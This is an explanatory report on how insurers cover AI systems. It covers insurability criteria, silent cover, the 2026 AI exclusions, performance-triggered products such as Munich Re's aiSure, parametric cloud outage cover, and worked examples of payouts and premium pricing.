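# Parametric and performance-triggered insurance for AI systems, and the correlated risk of shared models

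## How insurance pools losses and how AI is insured today

Parametric insurance pays an agreed sum when a measured index crosses a set value, whatever the policyholder lost. Farmers and governments buy it against drought, storms and earthquakes. A few insurers now apply the same idea to artificial intelligence (AI), paying when an AI system's error rate or the length of an outage exceeds a threshold agreed in advance. The German reinsurer Munich Re sells the best-known product of this kind, aiSure. These contracts are a small part of a changing market. Most insurers wrote their standard business policies before companies used AI widely and are only now deciding whether those policies should cover it.

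### Premiums, pooling and capital

An insurer collects a modest payment, the premium, from many customers and pays for the large losses that a few of them suffer. The limit is the most it will pay under a policy. Many policies also have a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the customer pays.

Suppose that 10,000 shops each face a 1% chance every year of a fire costing $100,000. An insurer covering all of them expects 100 fires a year and $10 million in claims, or $1,000 a shop. If the fires are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, the yearly number has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Only one year in 200 would have more than about 126 fires. With 100 shops, the insurer expects one fire, and an equally rare bad year has four. In general, the spread of total claims relative to their average shrinks with the square root of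 the number of policies.

Insurers hold capital to survive bad years, usually enough to cover the 1-in-200-year loss, which is the annual loss exceeded with a probability of 0.5%. To meet that standard, the large pool needs about $2.6 million beyond its expected claims, or $260 a shop. The small pool needs $300,000, or $3,000 a shop, which is three times the expected loss. Premiums have to cover expected claims, running costs and the return investors want on the capital. Pooling lowers premiums by reducing the capital needed for each policy.

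Insurers in turn buy insurance from reinsurers. The fire insurer might pay a reinsurer to cover its claims between $12 million and $20 million in a year. The reinsurer pools that risk with the risks of Japanese earthquakes, Florida hurricanes and European car accidents, which rarely cause large losses at the same time. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that this works only when losses are uncorrelated, which they are not when thousands of companies run the same AI model.

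### Three kinds of cover

Indemnity insurance pays for the actual loss after someone has assessed it. After a kitchen fire, for example, an adjuster inspects the damage and prices the repairs, and the insurer pays that amount less the deductible.

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to other people. If a customer slips on a wet shop floor and sues, the shop's insurer pays for the lawyers and any damages. This is normally indemnity cover too, since a court or settlement fixes the amount.

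A parametric policy pays out without anyone assessing the loss. A city might buy one that pays $5 million if the national seismological agency records an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more inside a named area. Nobody has to inspect a building, so the money can arrive within days, but the city receives $5 million whether the repairs cost $1 million or $50 million.

Companies that use AI can suffer losses themselves and face claims from others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) separates these two risks for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human oversight. An agent can damage the policyholder's data or operations, or harm a customer who then sues.

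### Which risks count as insurable

The usual test comes from Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, who published *Limits of Insurability of Risks* in 1982. Later writers count his criteria differently. CSIS lists nine, while Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, start from eight and compress them into six:

1. Chance: the loss strikes at random, unlike wear and tear.
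2. Assessability: the insurer can estimate how likely a loss is and how large it would be.
3. Independence: one policyholder's loss does not come with everyone else's.
4. Bounded maximum loss: there is a ceiling on what the insurer could have to pay.
5. Affordable premium: some price covers the insurer's costs and still attracts buyers.
6. Absence of intent: the policyholder does not cause the loss on purpose, and being insured does not make it careless (economists call that carelessness moral hazard).

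Leung and colleagues score eight AI perils against this list. Hallucination (a model confidently stating falsehoods) and drift (a model performing worse because real data have come to differ from the data it was built or tested on) meet all six criteria. "Shadow AI" (employees using tools their company never approved) fails on intent, and "AI-washing" (a company making false claims about its own AI) fails on intent and premium. Dependence on a few foundation models (general-purpose models on which many companies build their own products) fails on independence, maximum loss and premium.

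CSIS reports a much harsher verdict from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's own think tank, which in October 2025 judged generative AI against all nine criteria and found three violated and five under strain. According to CSIS, two of the three violated criteria are maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, but it gives the third as average loss in one passage and loss frequency in another. Information asymmetry means that the customer knows which models it runs and how carefully it runs them, while the insurer does not. The insurer then can't tell careless users from careful ones, and the riskiest users have the most reason to buy insurance. CSIS also cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, in which the Lloyd's Market Association warned that most answers were based on opinion because insurers collect little data on their customers'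 AI use.

Much of the disagreement arises because the Geneva Association judged generative AI as a single class of risk, while Leung and colleagues judged one peril at a time, under a policy whose limit already bounds the maximum loss. Leung and colleagues' condensed list of six criteria also has no obvious place for information asymmetry, which CSIS considers the most basic failure. Their pass for assessability is generous. They infer that insurers can price drift and hallucination because several insurers quote for them, yet they also report that no affirmative AI product in their study has a published claims history.

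The opposing case also has weaknesses. As evidence that AI losses have no stable average, CSIS cites four examples that involve different perils: C$812 for a false promise by Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million for a deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer that covered only one of these perils would face a narrower range of losses, which is one reason to base cover on a single measured failure.

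### Silent cover in older policies

Silent cover is an insurer's exposure to a risk that its policy neither names nor excludes. Until 2026, most AI losses in the United States fell under silent cover. Insurers absorbed them because nothing in the standard forms excluded them, according to Lyons in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026). Which policy applies depends more on the legal claim than on the technology, according to *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a note from the law firm Fenwick. One hiring tool could lead to a discrimination suit, a data breach claim and a shareholder action, each under a different policy.

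| Policy | What it normally covers | An AI loss that might fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Injury and property damage to others; defamation and similar harms in advertising | AI-generated output contributes to a worker's injury |
| Cyber | Data breaches and intrusions | Staff paste customer records into an outside AI tool |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' losses from faulty technology products or services | A software vendor's AI feature fails |
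| Directors and officers | Claims against a company's managers | Investors sue over exaggerated AI capabilities |
| Employment practices | Discrimination and unfair treatment at work | A screening tool rejects applicants unlawfully |
| Crime | Theft and fraud | A deepfaked executive orders a bank transfer |
| Media liability | Defamation and copyright claims over published material | AI-written marketing copy infringes a copyright |

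Insurers met this problem in 2017, when they learned from the NotPetya malware attack that they could have to pay for hacking losses under property policies that didn't mention hacking. Lloyd's then required that, by 2020, property reinsurance contracts in its market either cover cyber losses explicitly or exclude them. Leung and colleagues think AI makes this problem harder, because AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or just part of the background.

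Nobody has reliably measured how much AI risk falls under silent cover. Trout and colleagues say the "vast majority" of the risk from AI agents sits in silent cover that insurers have not priced. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit AI policies and gains if buyers distrust silent cover. CSIS reports that the broker Lockton Re reached a similar view in February 2026, finding that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risk.

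### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Most American general liability policies use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. Three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's summary of them. Form CG 40 47 is the broadest: the policy no longer pays for physical injuries, damaged property, or "personal and advertising injury" (defamation and similar harms) if the claim is one "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

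The definition of generative AI, as Lyons reports it, is broad: a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content "or responses". A chatbot plainly qualifies. Lyons also describes a miscalibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run, turning one error into thousands of identical claims. Insurers and customers may end up litigating whether that system's pass-or-fail result is a "response".

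W. R. Berkley, a large American commercial insurer, went further with what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. The wording quoted by CSIS excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer could refuse payment merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI played a part. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (2025), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, quotes another part of the clause, which applies to a company's "statements, disclosures, or representations" about AI. The policy might therefore not cover a shareholder suit over optimistic remarks about AI on an earnings call, even if no AI system had malfunctioned.

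Before an insurer can attach an AI exclusion to a policy, usually at renewal, it must file the wording with state regulators and get their approval. Nearly all the published numbers cover filings and approvals. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an April report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. Despite the article's title, these are records of filings, about 48 per state, and a single filing might be attached to thousands of policies or to none.

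The filings show that insurers have secured the right to withdraw cover, but they contain little evidence of how far insurers have used it. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG obtained this right and then said it had no current plans to use it. An insurer that excludes a tool found in nearly every office may also lose customers to one that does not.

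Since September the argument has moved to how broad the exclusions should be. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, told investors in October that a blanket exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). His colleague Nick Studer argued that where AI merely alters an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate AI's effect from the other causes of a loss. Brokers have an interest in objecting because they earn their living by placing cover, but the "arising out of" wording does invite that dispute. Doyle also said that AI claims had been very limited so far, so insurers are reacting mainly to losses they cannot estimate and to a rise in AI lawsuits, rather than to large sums already paid. More exclusions may follow. According to CSIS, Verisk confirmed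 in July that it was drafting some for AI agents.

### Affirmative products

Affirmative cover names the risk expressly. Specialist firms sell much of it, often backed by larger insurers' capital. CSIS puts the top limits at $25 million per customer for Armilla, which covers underperformance and hallucinations, and $50 million for AIUC. AXA XL added generative AI to a cyber policy in October 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, not for those that only subscribe to ChatGPT. Insurers find companies with their own models easier to check, but subscribers are far more common.

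The newest AI cover is a set of endorsements, or amendments to existing policies, that the cyber insurer Coalition announced on December 2, 2026. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) gives an example close to drift, in which a technology company's AI product deteriorates over time and a customer sues for negligence. This is ordinary liability cover, so the customer has to bring a claim, and the insurer pays what the technology company turns out to owe. Under Munich Re's aiSure, by contrast, a measured fall in performance itself triggers payment.

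Leung and colleagues have made the most detailed map of this market. They listed 55 AI threats, mainly from the catalogs that security specialists use, and 26 insurance items: 14 affirmative products, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairs from the same evidence, with language models helping to find sources. They then discussed their disagreements and used the more cautious code for any they couldn't resolve.

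| Code | Meaning | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs with a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public material names the threat or clearly captures it | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | Neither clearly covered nor excluded | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | An exclusion captures the threat | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No position | Unrelated product or too little evidence | 969 | 67.8% | – |

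The study codes insurers' public statements, not their policy wording. If a product page mentions hallucination, the pair counts as affirmative, even if conditions in the contract would defeat most claims. Leung and colleagues therefore call their affirmative counts an upper bound.

The coders' treatment of exclusions also raises the affirmative share. Berkley's form accounts for 39 excluded pairs and Verisk's for only three, because the coders counted only threats that the published Verisk wording directly captures. They concede that the wording probably excludes more in practice. If 36 more Verisk pairs were coded as excluded instead of as no position, matching Berkley's total, the affirmative share would drop from 52.7% to about 49%. The percentages also give a niche product the same weight as a policy that most businesses carry.

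That weighting helps explain why another map of coverage looks so different. CSIS reproduces a Geneva Association table, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that sets 14 categories of AI risk against eight standard types of corporate policy. Of its 112 cells, 13 are marked "available", nine "limited" and 90 "excluded". The table leaves out the specialist products that supply most of Leung and colleagues' affirmative codes. Some of its exclusions also have little to do with AI. For example, a general liability policy would not pay for a patent dispute whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

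How widely a threat is covered is a poor guide to how often it causes incidents. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that matched the same 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Drift had seven affirmative codes and no recorded incidents, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent peril, had three affirmative codes. Public records probably miss drift, because a model that slowly gets worse seldom makes the news. Detecting drift requires regular measurement against an agreed standard. aiSure, which has narrow cover (12 affirmative codes to AIUC's 44), depends on that measurement.

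## Performance triggers and what they pay

aiSure pays after a measured fall in a model's performance, and in most versions the amount depends on the customer's actual loss. Trade reporters often call it parametric because of the measured trigger, but a strictly parametric policy also fixes the payout in advance. An AI liability policy fixes neither the trigger nor the payout in advance.

Suppose a software company sells a bank a fraud detection model and promises that it will catch 98% of fraudulent transactions. In the first year it catches only 95%. What the bank receives depends on the type of contract:

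| Contract | What triggers payment | What sets the amount | What the bank receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure parametric cover | The catch rate falls below a set value | The policy | The agreed sum, perhaps $1 million, whether the missed frauds cost $200,000 or $3 million |
| Insured performance guarantee | The catch rate falls below the guaranteed 98% | The guarantee, usually by reference to the customer's loss | Compensation from the software company, whose insurer reimburses it |
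| AI liability cover | The bank makes a claim against the software company | A settlement or court judgment | Nothing until the software company settles or loses; its insurer also pays its lawyers |

### Cloud outage cover

Some insurers are trying true parametric triggers for AI, which pay a preset amount when a specific failure occurs, according to the Geneva Association. The clearest example of the method covers cloud outages rather than wrong answers from AI. In August, AIG (2026) launched its Parametric Cloud Outage Solution as an endorsement to its cyber policies in the United States. It pays according to a pre-agreed formula based on how long the service is down and what that could cost the customer. AIG developed the product with Parametrix, an insurance firm that monitors more than 750 data centers and over 9,000 software and other technology providers.

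Cover begins once an outage has lasted two hours, and there is no further deductible. If an online retailer's policy paid $20,000 for each hour after that, a seven-hour outage would bring it $100,000, even if most of its shoppers came back the next day. An ordinary cyber policy might pay nothing for the same outage, because such policies often have waiting periods of eight to 24 hours or more, according to Joe Weipert, an insurance executive quoted by the American Academy of Actuaries.

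Parametrix was already selling this kind of cover when Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, suffered a large outage on October 20, 2025. Artemis' *Parametrix pays claims swiftly after AWS outage triggers parametric policies* reports that Parametrix gave its partner insurers a breakdown of the outage within hours of its end. Within 24 hours it told brokers which clients were affected, and the brokers sent those clients a form for declaring a loss. Parametrix aimed to complete payment within two weeks of receiving the confirmation. Even in this clear example of parametric cover, the customer must confirm that it lost something, as in indemnity insurance.

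The policyholder does not take the measurements, which removes one source of dispute. But Parametrix both supplies the data and arranges the insurance, so it is not neutral. AIG's announcement does not mention AI models, but it includes "other cloud-based technology services", and companies usually access foundation models through the cloud. An outage at a model provider might therefore qualify, depending on the policy's terms, but wrong answers from a model that stayed online would not.

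### aiSure's three forms

Munich Re's aiSure covers wrong answers. The company issued its first AI policy in 2018, for an anti-fraud model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It first insured a large language model in 2019. Its white paper *Insuring Generative AI* divides aiSure into three forms.

Contractual Liabilities is for companies that sell AI. A vendor might guarantee that its model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. If the model catches fewer, the vendor owes its customers compensation and Munich Re bears the cost. Vendors need separate cover for such guarantees because technology errors and omissions policies often exclude liability that a company takes on by contract. Armilla AI's *AI Insurance* points out this gap, and Armilla sells products to fill it.

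Own Damages is for companies that use AI in their own operations. A carmaker that relies on AI for its final quality checks could insure itself against sending out defective cars because the AI's error rate had risen past a threshold. The cover doesn't depend on anyone suing the carmaker. In another example from Munich Re, a bank replaces its property valuers with its own models, and the insurer covers losses from mistakes "that a human valuer would not have made". Payment is much less automatic here, because someone has to judge what a competent valuer would have said.

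General Liabilities covers lawsuits. The white paper's example is a university that uses AI to sort applications and faces a class action for discrimination. Munich Re now also offers liability insurance under the aiSure name for claims that a model's output infringes copyright, including the legal costs.

Munich Re has tried to use measurement in this third form too. In Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger* (2024), Berger, then head of the AI insurance team, said his team could translate discrimination into an error rate on a fairness metric and price it with the same tools. But the white paper acknowledges that a user can lose a discrimination suit even if the model does well on the chosen metric. A court decides what the user owes, so the metric only helps the insurer set the premium. Leung and colleagues' description of aiSure as contractual liability cover behind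 a performance guarantee fits only its first form.

### The Mosaic version and the word "parametric"

In 2024 Munich Re was selling aiSure mainly through its own insurance companies, though Berger said it was open to working as a reinsurer. It began doing so in February 2026 with Mosaic Insurance, a Bermuda-based specialist insurer. Mosaic offers AI vendors limits of up to 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic's cyber specialists underwrite and market the product, and Munich Re contributes technical expertise, as Mixides reported in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (2026).

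Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, told Souter in *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage* that the cover is indemnity-based but "parametric-like", because it responds automatically when a model breaches a measurable threshold set in advance. The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses* mentions only "parametric-style automatic triggers" and omits the indemnity basis. In March, Bertram told the same newspaper in *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* that regulators were comfortable with the product because it ultimately indemnifies contractual payment obligations, which insurers have long done.

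The Mosaic product is therefore indemnity insurance with a performance trigger. If a model misses its target but the vendor owes its customers nothing, the policy pays nothing. Munich Re's white paper likewise requires, for generative AI, both that damage occur and that the model fall short on the agreed metric.

### Guarantees in practice

The distinction between parametric and indemnity cover is less clear when the guarantee itself promises a fixed sum. TWAICE, a German company founded in 2018, estimates the health of electric vehicle batteries from data, so manufacturers don't have to remove and test them. If an estimate is off by more than 2%, customers receive eight times what they paid, according to Carrier Management. This works like parametric cover for the customer, because the payment doesn't depend on any loss, but it is indemnity cover for TWAICE, because Munich Re pays a debt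 that TWAICE owes. Carrier Management takes "what they paid" to mean the price of the battery, but the price of TWAICE's service seems more likely, since few vendors would promise the value of eight batteries for one wrong reading.

Barkr uses AI to value luxury goods that borrowers pledge as collateral. According to Munich Re's *aiSure*, Barkr guarantees its valuations and pays the difference if they are wrong, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Suppose Barkr values a watch at $50,000, the borrower defaults, and the lender can sell the watch for only $38,000. On a simple reading of the guarantee, the lender would receive $12,000. The model's error equals the lender's loss here, so there is little to dispute except whether the lender sold the watch fairly.

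MKIII, a start-up with 11 employees, screens loan applicants for American credit unions and community banks and includes insurance in its service. Lucas, drawing on Financial Times reporting, writes in *AI makes mistakes?* that the cover pays if borrowers default more often than the model predicted because of "excess errors" by the model. It does not pay for defaults caused by interest rates, economic shocks or changes in regulation. The reinsurers Munich Re and Greenlight Re provide cover, and Armilla evaluated the software. MKIII said that lenders had together paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions of dollars of cover.

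Fraud detection is the oldest use of aiSure and the source of one of the few claims that Munich Re has described. Berger said that a model had, by chance, received more difficult cases than its training data contained, and its performance dropped. Nobody had made a mistake, so an insurer whose policy required negligence would probably have refused to pay. In a second claim, the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct outputs changed, and the client's monitoring and retraining did not catch up for a couple of months. The model made decisions automatically during that time, and the wrong ones cost the client money. Berger gave no amounts for either claim. He said Munich Re had not really seen a loss caused by a data science team's error.

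### The terms of a trigger contract

The parties first need a metric that both can measure. Bertram's examples are a valuation within 10% of the final sale price, a quality control system that finds 95% of defects and a fraud model that catches 98% of fraudulent transactions. A single metric can be misleading, since a fraud model could catch every fraud by blocking every transaction. A sensible guarantee would also cap the share of honest customers the model turns away.

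Generative AI is harder to score because many different answers to a question can be acceptable. Munich Re's white paper proposes limiting the guarantee to one specified task, restricting what users can ask, and defining clearly what counts as a hallucination or as harmful content. The insurer and the vendor then test the model on inputs that represent the whole permitted range. If the inputs are too sensitive to share, as medical records might be, human feedback can supply some of the evidence. These steps allow free-form answers to be counted as right or wrong, but the guarantee covers a much narrower use than most people make of a chatbot.

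The contract must also name the data used to check whether the model was right. Mosaic uses existing records that compare predictions with real outcomes. A house sale may reveal a bad valuation within weeks, but a bad loan can take years to default. Checking a battery estimate may require the laboratory test that TWAICE's software is meant to replace.

Whoever holds the performance data can influence the measured result. Parametrix monitors cloud services from outside, but a private fraud model's accuracy can be measured only from the records of the vendor and its customers. Munich Re says it will develop the evaluation process with the provider of a generative model, so the insurer can see the method, but the provider has a stake in the outcome. A careful contract would give the insurer the right to inspect the raw records and specify who settles disputes over whether an answer was wrong.

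Berger said that Munich Re's cover pays either for every error or once an error statistic crosses an agreed threshold. The first form suits a vendor that guarantees no errors. One example on the podcast Data Science Conversations is a 100% guarantee for software that finds faults in solar panels. The podcast also mentions a 99.9% guarantee for credit card fraud. Under the second form, the customer bears losses from the ordinary rate of error and the insurer covers the excess. Bertram said that Mosaic uses past predictions and outcomes to check that a vendor's guarantee is realistic, then sets a threshold for each model based on that guarantee.

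A long measurement period reduces the effect of bad luck but lets good months offset bad ones. The payment, up to an overall limit, can be based on the customer's proven loss, the size of the error (as with Barkr), a multiple of the price (as with TWAICE) or a fixed amount per error.

How automatically a contract pays depends most on its exclusions, because excluding some causes means someone must investigate why the threshold was missed. Mosaic leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to the vendor's cyber and errors and omissions policies. Berger, by contrast, described Munich Re's trigger as working regardless of the underlying reason, and the simplest contracts do work that way. MKIII's cover requires someone to separate defaults caused by the model's errors from defaults caused by the economy. Munich Re's summary of that cover includes losses from "shifts in borrower behavior",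 but a recession also changes how borrowers behave, so the same default could plausibly be attributed to either cause.

The last important clause covers changes to the model. Many vendors build on a foundation model that another company updates on its own schedule. Munich Re requires closer monitoring from these vendors and lists three ways to adapt a policy. The insurer can pause the policy when it detects or expects a significant drop in the foundation model's performance, move the threshold to keep the risk constant, or change the price. These options are reasonable for the insurer, because a threshold based on last year's model may mean little for this year's. But a pause based on an *expected* drop could remove the customer's cover shortly before it is needed, so the notice period and the treatment of errors already made deserve as much attention as the threshold.

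### A worked example

Take a hypothetical company whose model makes one million decisions a year. The contract guarantees an error rate of no more than 1% over the year, pays $50 for every error above that rate and has a limit of $5 million. The payment is the smaller of $5 million and

$50 × 1,000,000 × (measured error rate − 1%),

or zero if the rate is 1% or lower.

| Measured error rate | Errors | Errors above the guarantee | Amount under the formula | Payment |
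|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8,000 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1.4% | 14,000 | 4,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 11% | 110,000 | 100,000 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 20% | 200,000 | 190,000 | $9.5 million | $5 million |

At a 1.4% error rate, the contract pays as its buyer expects. The customer bears the first 10,000 errors, worth $500,000 at the same rate, as an ordinary cost of using the model. If the contract paid from the first error, it would owe $700,000, and the insurer would have to add the predictable $500,000 to the premium. Michael von Gablenz of Munich Re told the Financial Times that the company would cover error rates "from very low to high" and reflect them in the premium.

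If a serious fault raises the error rate to 20%, the formula's total is $9.5 million, but the policy's $5 million limit leaves $4.5 million uninsured. The payment reaches that limit at an error rate of 11%, so the insurer owes the same at 11% as at 50%. The customer bears the uninsured amount if the sale contract capped the vendor's guarantee at $5 million, but the vendor owes that amount if it promised $50 per excess error without a cap.

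The measurement period can matter as much as the price per error. Suppose the 1.4% average came from ten good months at 0.8% and two bad ones at 4.4%, with the same number of decisions each month. The payment is $200,000 if errors are measured over the whole year. With monthly measurement, the good months no longer offset the bad ones, so the payment rises to roughly $283,000 for about 5,667 excess errors in the two bad months.

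A change of model can change the payout just as much. If the insurer had responded to an update by raising the threshold to 1.3% for the whole year, the policy would have paid $50,000 for an error rate of 1.4%.

A fixed $50 per excess error also avoids having to identify the excess errors, which a contract that pays actual losses would require. With 14,000 errors and 10,000 allowed, nobody can say which 4,000 were the excess ones. The contract could pay the average loss instead. If all 14,000 errors cost the customer $840,000, the average is $60 and the excess costs $240,000. But the customer then has to document every loss, which removes much of the speed of a trigger. The flat rate is faster, but here it pays $200,000, which is $40,000 too little. This mismatch between payout and loss is known as basis risk.

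### Liability cover from Armilla and AIUC

Armilla, a Toronto company that designs and sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's, launched its AI liability policy in April 2025. The early version, sold with the insurer Chaucer, covered liability and legal defense after hallucinations, drift and other "mechanical" failures of a model (Insurance Journal, 2025). In January 2026, Armilla raised its aggregate limit to $25 million per organization and widened the policy to include wrong decisions by AI agents, leaks of private data, damage to other people's property and investigations under AI laws (Armilla AI, 2026). Its backers include Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex (Armilla AI, 2026).

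One item in the policy covers third parties' financial losses from drift or "measurable underperformance". This resembles aiSure, but a fall in accuracy doesn't trigger a payment by itself. A customer or another third party must suffer a loss and claim for it. The measurements may then serve as evidence, but the vendor's lawyers can contest what they prove.

*Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025) distinguishes Armilla Guaranteed, a performance guarantee for vendors backed by a group of reinsurers, from Armilla Insured, which is liability cover. Michael Giuliano of the broker McGill and Partners told Weldon that the guarantee pays if a chatbot operates outside its defined parameters and causes a financial loss. Under a typical errors and omissions policy, he said, the customer would have to sue the technology provider to access the cover. As with aiSure,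 the name Armilla alone does not identify which kind of contract a buyer has.

When AI liability cover is sold alongside older policies, insurers can disagree over which policy covers a claim. Armilla and Chaucer have tried to prevent this in their joint arrangement, Vanguard AI, by writing rules in advance that divide claims between them. Armilla's policy covers a model's behavior when no cyber event has occurred, and Chaucer's covers breaches, outages and technology services. The arrangement provides AI limits of $25 million or more, alongside $10 million for cyber losses. The rules should reduce disputes between the insurers, but an injured customer still has to show that someone owes it money.

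AIUC, whose limits run to $50 million, uses measurement to set premiums. Independent auditors test AI agents against a standard AIUC wrote, called AIUC-1, by trying to make them hallucinate, leak data or act dangerously, and safer systems cost less to insure (Fortune, 2025). The insurance could cover a sales agent that exposes customers' personal details or a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. In both cases, the claim arises from the harm and its consequences, and the test results affect only the premium. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first company to go live with a policy backed by AIUC-1.

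Newer entrants have mostly followed the liability model. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reported that in November Cowbell announced a standalone policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. Liability cover makes sense for general-purpose agents. A fraud model has a meaningful error rate because it repeats one task many times, but an agent that answers emails, books travel and changes customer records has no single error rate to guarantee.

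### Why companies choose triggers

The insurance appeals to vendors mainly because it helps them sell. Customers often insist on long trials before trusting an AI system, and Munich Re argues that an insured guarantee can replace those trials. A small company's guarantee is worth little on its own, however accurate its model. MKIII, which has 11 employees, could hardly compensate lenders for a large number of bad loans, but Munich Re could. The insurance also takes a potential liability off the vendor's balance sheet. Mosaic adds that losses such as undetected fraud can exceed the price of the software, so a refund may not cover them.

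Buyers don't have to prove that anyone was negligent. That matters because an AI system can make costly errors even when competent people have built and tested it properly, as happened in Munich Re's fraud claim. Companies that use their own models may also have nobody to sue. Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024) cites the property company Zillow, whose models misjudged house prices in its business of buying and reselling homes. Zillow closed the business in 2021, and 2,000 employees lost their jobs. Liability insurance would not cover such a loss, because Zillow had relied on its own forecasts, but own-damage cover could in principle insure part of it.

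Some lenders buy the insurance because it lets them hold less capital against their loans. MKIII's co-founder, Bryan Adler, told the Financial Times that "the main value is the capital relief", which lenders get even in years when the contract pays nothing.

Policies can pay quickly when an outsider can measure the index, as the cloud outage payments showed. Fast payment is less certain when the trigger is a model's accuracy. Mosaic and Munich Re say that measurable data lets them settle quickly without lengthy investigations, but outsiders can't check this because none of these products has a published claims history. The parties may have to wait a year for the outcomes and agree on which predictions were wrong before they can apply the formula, even if applying it takes only minutes.

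Insurers like triggers because they can estimate an error rate more easily than the result of a lawsuit. *Mind the Gap* counted 137 AI-related suits in a George Washington University database in February 2024. Most were unresolved, and Munich Re said it could not yet comment on the size of damages or the length of trials. A model with a million past decisions gives insurers far more data. Prosiegel (2023), in *Insuring AI*, compares an AI insurer, which pays when errors across a portfolio of predictions exceed expectations, to a reinsurer, which does the same for losses across a portfolio of policies. Munich Re accordingly describes aiSure as suited to frequent, small losses that add up.

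The known maximum appeals to everyone. Steve Morris, who runs a marketing agency, told Weldon that a "quantifiable ceiling on potential losses" reassures legal teams that have been holding back AI projects. The limit caps the insurer's losses, but it caps the vendor's only if the sale contract makes the guarantee the customer's sole remedy. Otherwise a customer with $9.5 million of losses can accept the $5 million and sue the vendor for the rest.

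## Estimating how often an AI system will miss its guarantee

Once a contract ties payments to error rates, the insurer must estimate how likely each error rate is, with almost no past claims to learn from. Munich Re bases its premium on the model's robustness, meaning how likely the model is to underperform and how badly. It assesses robustness by inspecting how the vendor built the model and then testing the model.

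### From inspection to premium

Michael Berger described the process to Emerj, an AI research firm. The vendor and Munich Re first agree on the uses for which the model is valid, because the guarantee covers only those uses. Munich Re's research scientists then examine how the vendor generates and labels its data, and how it trains, tests, monitors and retrains the model. They check that labeling stays consistent over the model's life. If a bank's staff began counting disputed payments as fraud, the measured error rate would change even if the model stayed the same.

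An insurer needs to inspect the vendor's tests because a flawed test can produce a good score. If a vendor tries 50 versions of a model and reports the best result on one test set, part of that result is luck. The insurer needs held-out data, cases that nobody used to build the model or to choose between versions. Prosiegel says Munich Re's review of the performance data covers stress tests, variation over time, variation between subsets of cases, and the business outlook. A model with monthly error rates between 3.8% and 4.2% is a better risk than one that varies between 1% and 7%, even if both average 4%.

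The insurer uses this evidence to estimate a probability distribution for the future error rate. Berger said the guarantee threshold depends on representing that distribution well.

Suppose a model made 80 errors on 2,000 held-out cases, a rate of 4%. It will handle 10,000 cases next year, and the policy will pay $1,000 for each error above the guaranteed rate. The test and the coming year are both samples, so next year's rate can differ from 4% even if nothing changes. The standard deviation of the difference is

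√(0.04 × 0.96 × (1/2,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 0.48 percentage points.

The insurer then needs a rule for turning the distribution into a price. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, use one based on European insurance regulation. With the values from their case study, it is

premium = 1.15 × expected payment + 0.06 × (average payment in the worst 5% of years − expected payment).

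The extra 15% covers running costs and profit, and the 6% is the annual cost of the capital held for bad years. The rule was designed for liability insurance but can be applied to any distribution of payments. The table applies it to the example, using a normal approximation.

| Errors the policy pays for | Chance of any payment | Expected payment | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error | Almost 100% | $400,000 | $466,000 |
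| Errors above 4% | 50% | $19,000 | $27,000 |
| Errors above 4.5% | 15% | $3,700 | $7,000 |
| Errors above 5% | 2% | $330 | $750 |
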